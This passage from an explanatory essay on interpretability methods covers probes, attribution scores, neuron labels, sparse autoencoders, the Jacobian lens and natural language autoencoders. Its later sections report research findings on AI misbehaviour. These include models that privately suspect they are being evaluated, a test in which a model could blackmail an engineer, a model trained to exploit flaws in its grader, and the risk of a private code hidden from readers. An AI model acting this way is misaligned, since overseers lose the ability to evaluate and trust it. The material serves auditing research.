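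| Does it need structural resemblance? | No | No, though it may supply the information | No |

None of the standards requires first-order resemblance, and none requires structural resemblance by definition. The formulas of Pohl and colleagues give the same values however the states are labeled, so the scrambled temperature code gets 1 for both sensitivity and specificity, as the mercury column does. Yetman, following Shea, treats structural correspondence as only one way for a state to carry information. The choice of probe can still introduce a requirement of structural resemblance. A linear probe that separates nouns from verbs only requires the two groups to lie on opposite sides of a boundary, but one that predicts latitude requires the order and spacing of the states along some direction to match the order and spacing of the places' latitudes.

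Yetman objects to Harding's third condition on the grounds that accurate states don't always lead to success, nor inaccurate ones to failure. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will fail reliably, and a driver who keeps to the highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. This is true but compatible with Harding's condition, which requires only that errors be possible and that correcting them should help on suitable inputs.

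The condition also helps to decide between rival contents. In the earlier example, a network's training photographs showed grass exactly when they showed a dog, and the network labels an empty lawn "dog". If the unit's content is "grass", the unit is already accurate. If its content is "dog", correcting it to "no dog" will fix the network's answer, which favours "dog" as long as the task is to name dogs. However, the same edit removes the unit's signal for grass, so it breaks Harding's rule against disturbing other properties. Harding accepts that when two properties can't be separated in this way, it may be indeterminate which one the states represent.

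### Whether a text predictor can be wrong by its own lights

Harding's third condition presupposes a task, and some people doubt that a language model's training task allows for the right kind of error. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* presents this difficulty in a dialogue between John and Steve. Steve observes that when a language model writes that the earth is flat, we can call the sentence false, just as we can call a sentence in Wikipedia false, but we are then applying our own standard. He suggests that by the model's own standard, it is predicting the next token well and so isn't misrepresenting anything.

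The dialogue's main answer is to appeal to functions, as Millikan does. If training selected a state for being active when horses are present, the state is in error when a cow at night activates it. Williams and colleagues likewise define a representation as a component whose function is to encode information.

A reader commenting on the dialogue proposes a test that doesn't depend on history. Suppose an observer's "horse" state leads the observer to predict confidently that a torch will reveal a horse. If the torch reveals a cow, the state was wrong. But if the state leads the observer to predict brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, it means "horse or cow". The reader prefers this test partly because people can be wrong about whether something is a star or a comet, even though the distinction never mattered to anyone's survival.

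Steve's argument seems to confuse a model's sentences with its internal states. A model that continues a flat-earther's blog with "the earth is flat" has made a good prediction, and its states may accurately represent what the blogger believes. But if a story has introduced a mare and the model's state represents the animal as a cow, the model will predict mooing and milking, which the following sentences will contradict. The state is then wrong even by the standard of prediction, and correcting it should lower the model's loss. So text predictors can misrepresent at least some of what a text describes.

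Error is harder to judge when text and world disagree. If most writers name Sydney as Australia's capital, correcting a model's state to "Canberra" will make its predictions worse. Whether the original state was wrong then depends on whether we judge it by the standard of pre-training or of fine-tuning that rewards true answers. Harding avoids the issue by letting the researcher specify the task, which is reasonable for explaining a particular failure. But "by its own lights" should mean by the standard of what the model was trained to do, and most current models have had both kinds of training.

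### A probe for places

Barenholtz's 2026 probe, fitted to Llama-2's states to predict the locations of places, is a good case for trying out Harding's standard because several experiments bear on it.

The probe easily meets the information condition. It predicts the coordinates of places it hasn't seen, and some local geographic information remained after Barenholtz controlled for countries and fixed word vectors, a method much like conditional probing.

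The evidence on use is weaker. When Chen and colleagues shifted the models' internal states for cities away from the cities' true coordinates, the models' answers about countries got worse, which is consistent with those states representing location. But Harding also requires that the edit leave other properties unchanged, and this edit probably changed what the states indicated about the country too.

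The misrepresentation condition has the same problem. Pushing states towards the true coordinates led to a slight improvement, but the edit could have corrected errors about either the location or the country. On present evidence, the models seem to use something like a place's country or region, but it is unproven that they use its coordinates.

The probe does well on new places in the parts of the world used to fit it but fails on a continent left out of the fitting, which supports this cautious reading. The probe may be partly at fault, since a line fitted to some continents can easily go wrong when extended to another, even if the model has a good map in some other format. But a probe that had found a single scale of latitude running through all the model's states should have done better.

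A more decisive test would alter the model's internal state for a town so that the probe's latitude reading moves north by a realistic amount, while the readings of probes for the town's country and usual word associations stay constant. The experimenter would then ask the model which of two towns in that country is further north. If the answers changed as the new latitude predicts, including for towns on a continent not used to fit the probe, the latitude itself would meet the use condition.

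## Whether attribution scores and feature labels show what a state represents

A probe can find only what a researcher has thought to look for, such as latitude, but attribution and labelling methods don't need a guess in advance. An attribution method identifies which parts of the input, or which internal units, contributed to something a network does. A labelling method describes in words what an internal unit seems to be about. The results of either method may not show what the network represents, though they are easy to read that way.

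### Scores and the contrasts behind them

The simplest attribution score is the gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast $F$ changes when $x_i$ alone changes slightly. Here $F$ can be a network's output, such as its score for "dog", or the activity of an internal unit. The variable $x_i$ can be the brightness of a pixel or the activity of a unit in an earlier layer.

Suppose an alarm receives one signal from a smoke detector and another from a heat detector, each between 0 and 1, and computes

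$$y=\min(1,\;x_1+x_2)$$

At (1, 1) the signals add up to 2, so a small change in either doesn't affect the output, and both get a gradient score of 0. These scores are correct, but they don't explain why the alarm is ringing.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed *integrated gradients* in 2017 to deal with such cases. A researcher chooses a baseline input $x'$, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

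$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores are *complete*, meaning they add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. From the baseline (0, 0), the two signals rise together. Each has a gradient of 1 until they reach 0.5 and 0 after that, so each gets a score of 0.5. From the baseline (1, 0), only the heat signal changes, and the alarm is already ringing, so both scores are 0.

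| Question about the alarm at (1, 1) | Smoke | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Would a small change in this signal alter the output? (gradient) | 0 | 0 |
| What took the output from its value at (0, 0) to its value now? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What took the output from its value at (1, 0) to its value now? | 0 | 0 |

An attribution score describes a contrast between the actual input and some other input. Choosing a different input for comparison can change the score even though the network stays the same, so different scores can all be right.

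Attribution scores don't determine what $y$ represents, whichever contrast we choose. If the inputs were smoke and heat, we would probably say that $y$ represents a fire. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ came from a ticket reader and a staff-pass reader at a turnstile, we would say that $y$ represents permission to enter, even though all the scores would be the same as in the fire case.

### Maps that look right

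For photographs, researchers usually display attribution scores as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. A map in which the dog is bright and the lawn is dark looks like good evidence that the network recognised the dog. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the last layer and working back to the first. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels.

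Plain gradients gave different maps once the weights were random. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map even with random weights in the upper layers. It behaved much like an edge detector, which can outline an object without a trained network. With integrated gradients, randomising the weights changed the ranking of the pixels, but the object's outline remained visible. The formula multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of 0 in any network.

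Some of these maps were convincing because they looked like the photograph. This is first-order resemblance between the input and the explanation, and it is no evidence about the states in between. A method can also pass the tests without being informative. For example, the gradient passes them but still gives both of the alarm's signals a score of 0.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods whose scores are complete and linear, meaning that the scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of their scores. Integrated gradients and SHAP, another popular method, both qualify. If the network could be any of a fairly rich class of functions, then any rule that uses these scores to infer how the output would respond to a change in part of the input has, in the worst case, a true positive rate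 no higher than its false positive rate.

A function of a single input shows why. With a baseline of 0, integrated gradients gives the input $x=1$ a score of $F(1)-F(0)$, whatever happens in between. Take three functions that all go from 0 to 1. The first rises steadily, the second reaches 1 halfway and stays there, and the third rises to 2 halfway and then falls back to 1. All three get a score of 1, but their slopes at $x=1$ are 1, 0 and −2, so one can't tell from the score whether slightly increasing the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the network on changed inputs. At $x=0.9$, the three functions give 0.9, 1 and 1.2, so slightly decreasing the input lowers the first output, leaves the second unchanged and raises the third.

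These results still stand, but in recent work researchers often attribute outputs to internal units, use the scores to shortlist units, and then test those units by intervening. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use gradients to trace a language model's output back to neurons in its MLP blocks. They find that about 100 neurons are enough to control the model's behaviour on a grammar task. A note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a unit's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing the unit will steer the model's behaviour. The impossibility theorems matter much less for this approach, because researchers don't have to infer the effect of a change from the score alone.

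Such a search can still miss units that matter, as the alarm example shows. With both detectors at 1, the alarm keeps ringing unless both are switched off, so the gradient and an intervention on one detector at a time would each suggest that neither matters. Even with a perfect list of the units that matter, we still wouldn't know what any of them represents.

### Labels from the inputs that excite a unit

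Most labels come from running a large body of text through a model, collecting the passages on which a unit is most active, and looking for what those passages have in common. Models have far too many units for people to label by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. A second language model then uses only the label to predict how active the unit will be on other passages. The closer its predictions are to the unit's actual activity, the higher the label scores.

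This follows the view that a state represents whatever causes it, and it has the same problem as the crude theory about the frog. One neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. "Cat or car" fits the neuron's responses just as "fly or pellet" fitted those of the frog's cell. Interpretability researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it seems to respond to unrelated things.

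The leading explanation was *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can hold three features if the features point in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). As long as only one feature is present at a time, the neurons' activations show which one it is, but the first neuron takes part in all three. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* warns against equating superposition with the observation that a neuron responds to several features. If a network stores two features in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

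Researchers therefore began to label combinations of neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(h)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* reports that a human evaluator, who didn't know which units were features and which were neurons, found the features of a small model much more interpretable than its neurons. It also reports that automated labels predicted the activity of features better than that of neurons.

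Labelling a unit by the inputs that excite it most assumes that stronger activity means a better example, so the order of the unit's activity must match the order of some property in the world. That match is a modest form of structural resemblance. The mercury column from the first section has it, since its two highest readings come from 40° and 30°, and the obvious label is "hot". The two highest values of the scrambled code, 9 and 7, come from 30° and 10°. Someone labelling the code by those two inputs would probably call it polysemantic, although each of its states stands for exactly one temperature.

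Random networks are a useful check on these labels, as they were for saliency maps. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. The features got automated scores similar to those of features from trained models. This can happen because an untrained model still has a different state for every prompt, so its states depend on the words, and an autoencoder may find a direction that is active whenever the text contains "boat". The label "boat" then predicts very well when the feature is active. It correctly describes what the feature responds to, but the model has learned nothing about boats and does nothing useful with the feature. In Dretske's terms, the feature may indicate boats without having the function of indicating them.

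A trained network can contain units that respond to inputs but have no effect on any output. Theiss and colleagues added such units to their networks. Each responded to some inputs more than others, so the usual procedure would give it a label. A high score for a label is therefore evidence only that the unit responds reliably.

### Labels from what a unit adds

The alternative is to label a unit by its effects. In most current language models, the activity of an MLP neuron is a product of two factors:

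$$a=\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)$$

where $h$ is the vector that enters the block, and $g$ and $u$ are the neuron's own weights. The first factor acts as a gate. SiLU is a smooth relative of the function that replaces negative values with zero, so when $g\cdot h$ is strongly negative the gate is shut and the neuron does almost nothing. When the gate is open, the second factor can make $a$ positive or negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where the vector $w$ is the same for every input. It can therefore add more or less of one thing, or subtract it, and nothing else.

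*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) looks at what each neuron adds as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards "John" both when it names the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it names the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated description, which a third-party system wrote to explain when it fires, never mentions John. This is unsurprising, because passages about password cracking and passages about the Gospels have little else in common. When its gate is open, the neuron is active only in the negative direction, so it adds $-w$, and anyone who looked only at $w$ would get its effect backwards.

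This neuron is as polysemantic as the cat-and-car neuron when judged by the inputs that activate it, but it has one simple effect. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts in a single contribution in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron may still fire on unrelated inputs, and it may add one thing when its activity is positive and something different when it is negative.

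Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to other layers across most of the model. Facts were more spread out across neurons. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to that fact.

Labels of this kind follow Millikan's theory more closely than Neander's, since they depend on what later parts of the network do with a state. But the consumer of a language model's states ultimately has to produce a word, and this affects what the labels are about. The program and the evangelist share only a name, so the neuron's contribution helps when "John" is the right word to write, and concluding that the neuron represents a person would be a mistake. Effects can also be too coarse to tell neurons apart, since one neuron might promote "John" in lists of English kings and another might promote it in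 questions about the Bible. A researcher also needs to know what activates each one to predict when it will help or do harm.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore select neurons by both what activates them and what effects they have. The selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods. The steering result is better evidence of what the neurons represent than a high label score, because a neuron with no effect on the model's output could detect harmful text but couldn't steer the model.

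### The case that most neurons have one main job

The case for neurons became widely known in October 2026 through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an American interpretability start-up. Cammarata, who helped to discover the cat-and-car neuron, now argues that he and others misread the classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese language model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

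He explains most apparent mixtures by what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron extends during training from one thing to something adjacent, and then to something adjacent to that. One neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" and so looks like an arbitrary addition unless you know about the middle step.

He also argues that the deep layers of InceptionV1 were hard to read because of ordinary flaws in its architecture. When he retrained the network with later improvements but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things, so one neuron might respond to many kinds of car.

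Cammarata now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and the faces of foxes, and that rounded shapes push its activity the other way. This is a good sign, because with enough ingenuity one can find something in common among almost any set of images, and a description that also covers new images is harder to dismiss. But changing "cat or car" to "V shape" creates the same problem as changing "fly or pellet" to "small dark moving thing". If the neuron represents V shapes, it makes no mistake when it fires at the corner of a pool table. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with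 the V shape as their common feature. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking only at what makes the neuron fire. It would help to know whether later layers use its activity to recognise animals and vehicles or to trace contours.

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure is rough, because it depends on how much weak activity one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds more weakly to "MAGA" hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the *Titanic* to other voyages and steam engines. Some apparent mixtures were also errors caused by the tool, which looked only at the text before a word. When the *Titanic* neuron seemed to fire for no reason, its activity often predicted that the next word would be "boat".

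The 90 per cent is not directly comparable with the 1.7 per cent of neurons that Cammarata's project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023, because that project used a different model and a different standard. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way, but the choice of what counts as one meaning probably affects the estimate much more.

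An OpenAI employee thought the essay might mark a major moment in scientific history, while specialists thought it changed little. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an optimistic commentary, begins by acknowledging that Cammarata may be wrong about the finding, or only about its importance. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK reports that he thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also doubts that describing neurons one by one can guarantee a complete picture. According to the Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could have a very different role when it fires with one for socks.

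Older networks also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the directions along which its activity varies most. Explanations that used these directions captured more of what the network does and were easier for people to understand. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is the sort of early design he considers flawed, but that would mean the value of studying single neurons depends on the architecture.

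The companion paper, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, gives more exact tests. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, which uses only some of its MLP blocks, the "experts", for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activity on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. An AI agent then experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each. From these descriptions alone, a second model could do several things:

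| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that excite the neuron from random text | 95% correct |
| Predict the neuron's strong activity token by token, and put the prediction in place of the real activity | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron |
| Write text that excites the neuron | Stronger activity than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first result is weaker than it looks, because random text is an easy contrast. A judge given the description "the western United States" would almost certainly do well on a neuron that responded only to Colorado. Passages about Utah would be a better test. The second result is much more informative, since a description has to be precise enough for the rest of the model to work with predictions made from it. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example,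 has a rare second role involving tornadoes.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how the first of these findings, about weak activity, holds up across 23 open models. With the same 2.9 per cent limit on the rise in loss, the share of neurons a model has to keep on each token falls as models grow, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for one token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen model that Goodfire tested, the kept share is about 18 per cent rather than 7.8 once the count includes an expert that is always on. The group hasn't yet published its test of the 90 per cent claim.

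These counts suggest that a network's behaviour can be hard to understand even when each of its neurons is easy to understand. They are consistent with Cammarata, since each of the 286,000 neurons could have a single clear job. But nobody can read that many labels to understand one word of output, so someone has to summarise them, and a summary can leave out the combination of neurons that matters.

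### Words a state is poised to produce

The *Jacobian lens*, described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026), also avoids labelling units one by one. It identifies the words that a whole state would tend to make the model say. Shone and Dunlap used it to interpret what the neurons they studied add.

The lens is an attribution score averaged over many contexts. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers compute how a small change in the state at one position would change the model's final state there and at every later position. They average the results over positions and over a thousand prompts:

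$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

To read a state $h_\ell$, the method multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and passes the result through the model's usual last step, which converts a final state into scores for every word or word piece in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those that the state would, on average, make the model more likely to output, now or later.

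In the alarm example, the gradient at (1, 1) is 0 for both signals. If all combinations of signals are equally likely, then half the time the signals add up to less than 1, so the average gradient is 0.5 for each. This average shows that smoke tends to set off the alarm, but it doesn't describe the case at (1, 1). Averaging can also hide something a network always uses. If the output is the product of two numbers, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, then the gradient for the first number equals the second number, which averages 0 over many cases. A lens built from that average would show nothing, even though changing the first number's sign always reverses the output's sign.

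The words that appear in the lens are often in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while the model was writing numbers. In other tests it picked up a bug in computer code and the biological function of a protein, given only the protein's sequence. It also showed "fake" and "fictional" during some safety evaluations, and removing the corresponding components from the model's states could lead to malicious behaviour that had been absent.

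Interventions suggest that these states matter more for some tasks than for others. According to Anthropic's summary, when researchers stopped the model from using them, it still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but lost more complex abilities. The model could also use the same state for "France" to find the country's capital, currency or continent. In a case like this, describing the state's content explains something, because all these uses concern France. The patterns have these effects even though they are smaller in magnitude than other parts of the state, much like the weak signal for the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' networks.

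Still, a model could be disposed to say "fake" because it represents its whole situation as staged, or because it has detected a forged document within the story. The lens's list of words doesn't distinguish these, so it can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a representation should be. The lens also works mainly for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

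### Descriptions trained to rebuild a state

Sentences can make the distinctions that lists of words can't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model to translate its states into text and back. The *verbaliser* receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor*, $R$, sees only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two,

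$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(z)\rVert^2$$

which rewards the verbaliser for any text that helps the reconstructor. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without a suitable starting point, some verbalisers ended up writing garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of ordinary passages that another model has written. At this stage, the reconstructions account for 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the states. Further training brings this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

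The two copies might develop a private code, in which the wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it, or translating it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the reconstructor probably relies mostly on the plain meaning. Descriptions also got better during training at revealing known facts, such as a user's occupation when the context implied it, but some gains were small. Accuracy on one classification task rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

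Editing the description of a model's state can change what the model does. Given the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 rhymed it with "rabbit", and the descriptions of its state at the end of that first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, ran both versions of the description through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's state. The model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the edit succeeded only about half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the model's instructions implied a reward for even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common than a random edit of the state did. The change to the description didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by promoting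 a word.

The best confirmation came from outside the model, in its training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

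The descriptions nevertheless contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

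A further test suggests why. Deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the passage hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. For example, the name of the wrong Korean chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. A false sentence can therefore improve reconstruction, so training creates no incentive to remove it.

These error rates cover only statements about the text the model was reading, which anyone can check. Statements about what the model suspects or intends are more interesting, but they can't be checked this way. To test descriptions saying that the model suspects a test, the researchers compared how often they appeared in evaluations and in ordinary coding sessions. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript if any mentioned an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations,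 they counted more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. They counted only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. If the descriptions had raised false alarms even 1 per cent of the time, about 40 per cent of the coding sessions would have been counted by chance.

Making prompts more realistic tended to lower the measure, and pushing the model's states towards or away from suspicion moved it in the expected direction. The measure therefore probably tracks something real, but it isn't a probability. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected it was being tested, because 50 tokens often missed the relevant part of a long answer.

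A verbaliser's descriptions can also include information it learned in training, just as a powerful probe can learn its task from the labels. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the model that graded its answers. Agents that could use the verbaliser's descriptions often discovered this without seeing any of the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't help. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so when it mentioned a made-up Oxford study from the training data, that detail might have come from the state it was given or from its own weights. The difference hardly matters to an auditor who wants to find the flaw, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what that particular state represents. Giving the altered model's states to a verbaliser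 that started as a copy of the unaltered model would help to separate the two sources.

### What each method takes for granted

None of these methods requires a state to share a property with what it represents, but they rely on different assumptions about how the states are arranged.

| Method | What determines its result | What it assumes about the arrangement of states |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients and integrated gradients, from output to input | How the output responds to the input | Nothing |
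| Labels from the most exciting inputs | What a unit responds to | Stronger activity means a better example |
| Labels from what a unit adds | What later parts of the network receive from the unit | Twice the activity contributes twice as much of the same thing |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of a state on later words | Each word has a direction with much the same effect in most contexts |
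| Sparse and natural language autoencoders | How well a short description rebuilds the state | Larger differences between states matter more |

The last assumption is the riskiest. Network A's hidden layer is $(x_1, 10x_2)$, and the network uses only $x_1$. A description of that layer could account for 99 per cent of the variance and still omit $x_1$. A real autoencoder that accounts for 60 to 80 per cent leaves much more of the variance unexplained, so it could more easily omit something the network uses.

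The Jacobian lens doesn't have this problem. Suppose someone stretches the states with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts the next layer so that the model's outputs stay the same. The lens matrix becomes $JQ^{-1}$ and the state becomes $Qh$, so the result is

$$JQ^{-1}Qh=Jh$$

exactly as before. In models that rescale the residual stream, only rotations are usually possible there, and these wouldn't affect reconstruction error either. But the point about importance remains, since even in a fixed model the largest components of a state need not be the ones that later layers use.

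Researchers could test whether a description captures what a model uses by replacing the model's real states with ones a reconstructor produces from their descriptions, and measuring how much the model's answers change. If a description accounts for 70 per cent of the variance but preserves nearly every answer, the missing part was mostly unimportant for those answers. If many answers change, the description has left out something the model depends on, even if it sounds sensible. Researchers could then add words to the description until the original answers return, which would identify the missing content by its effect on behaviour.
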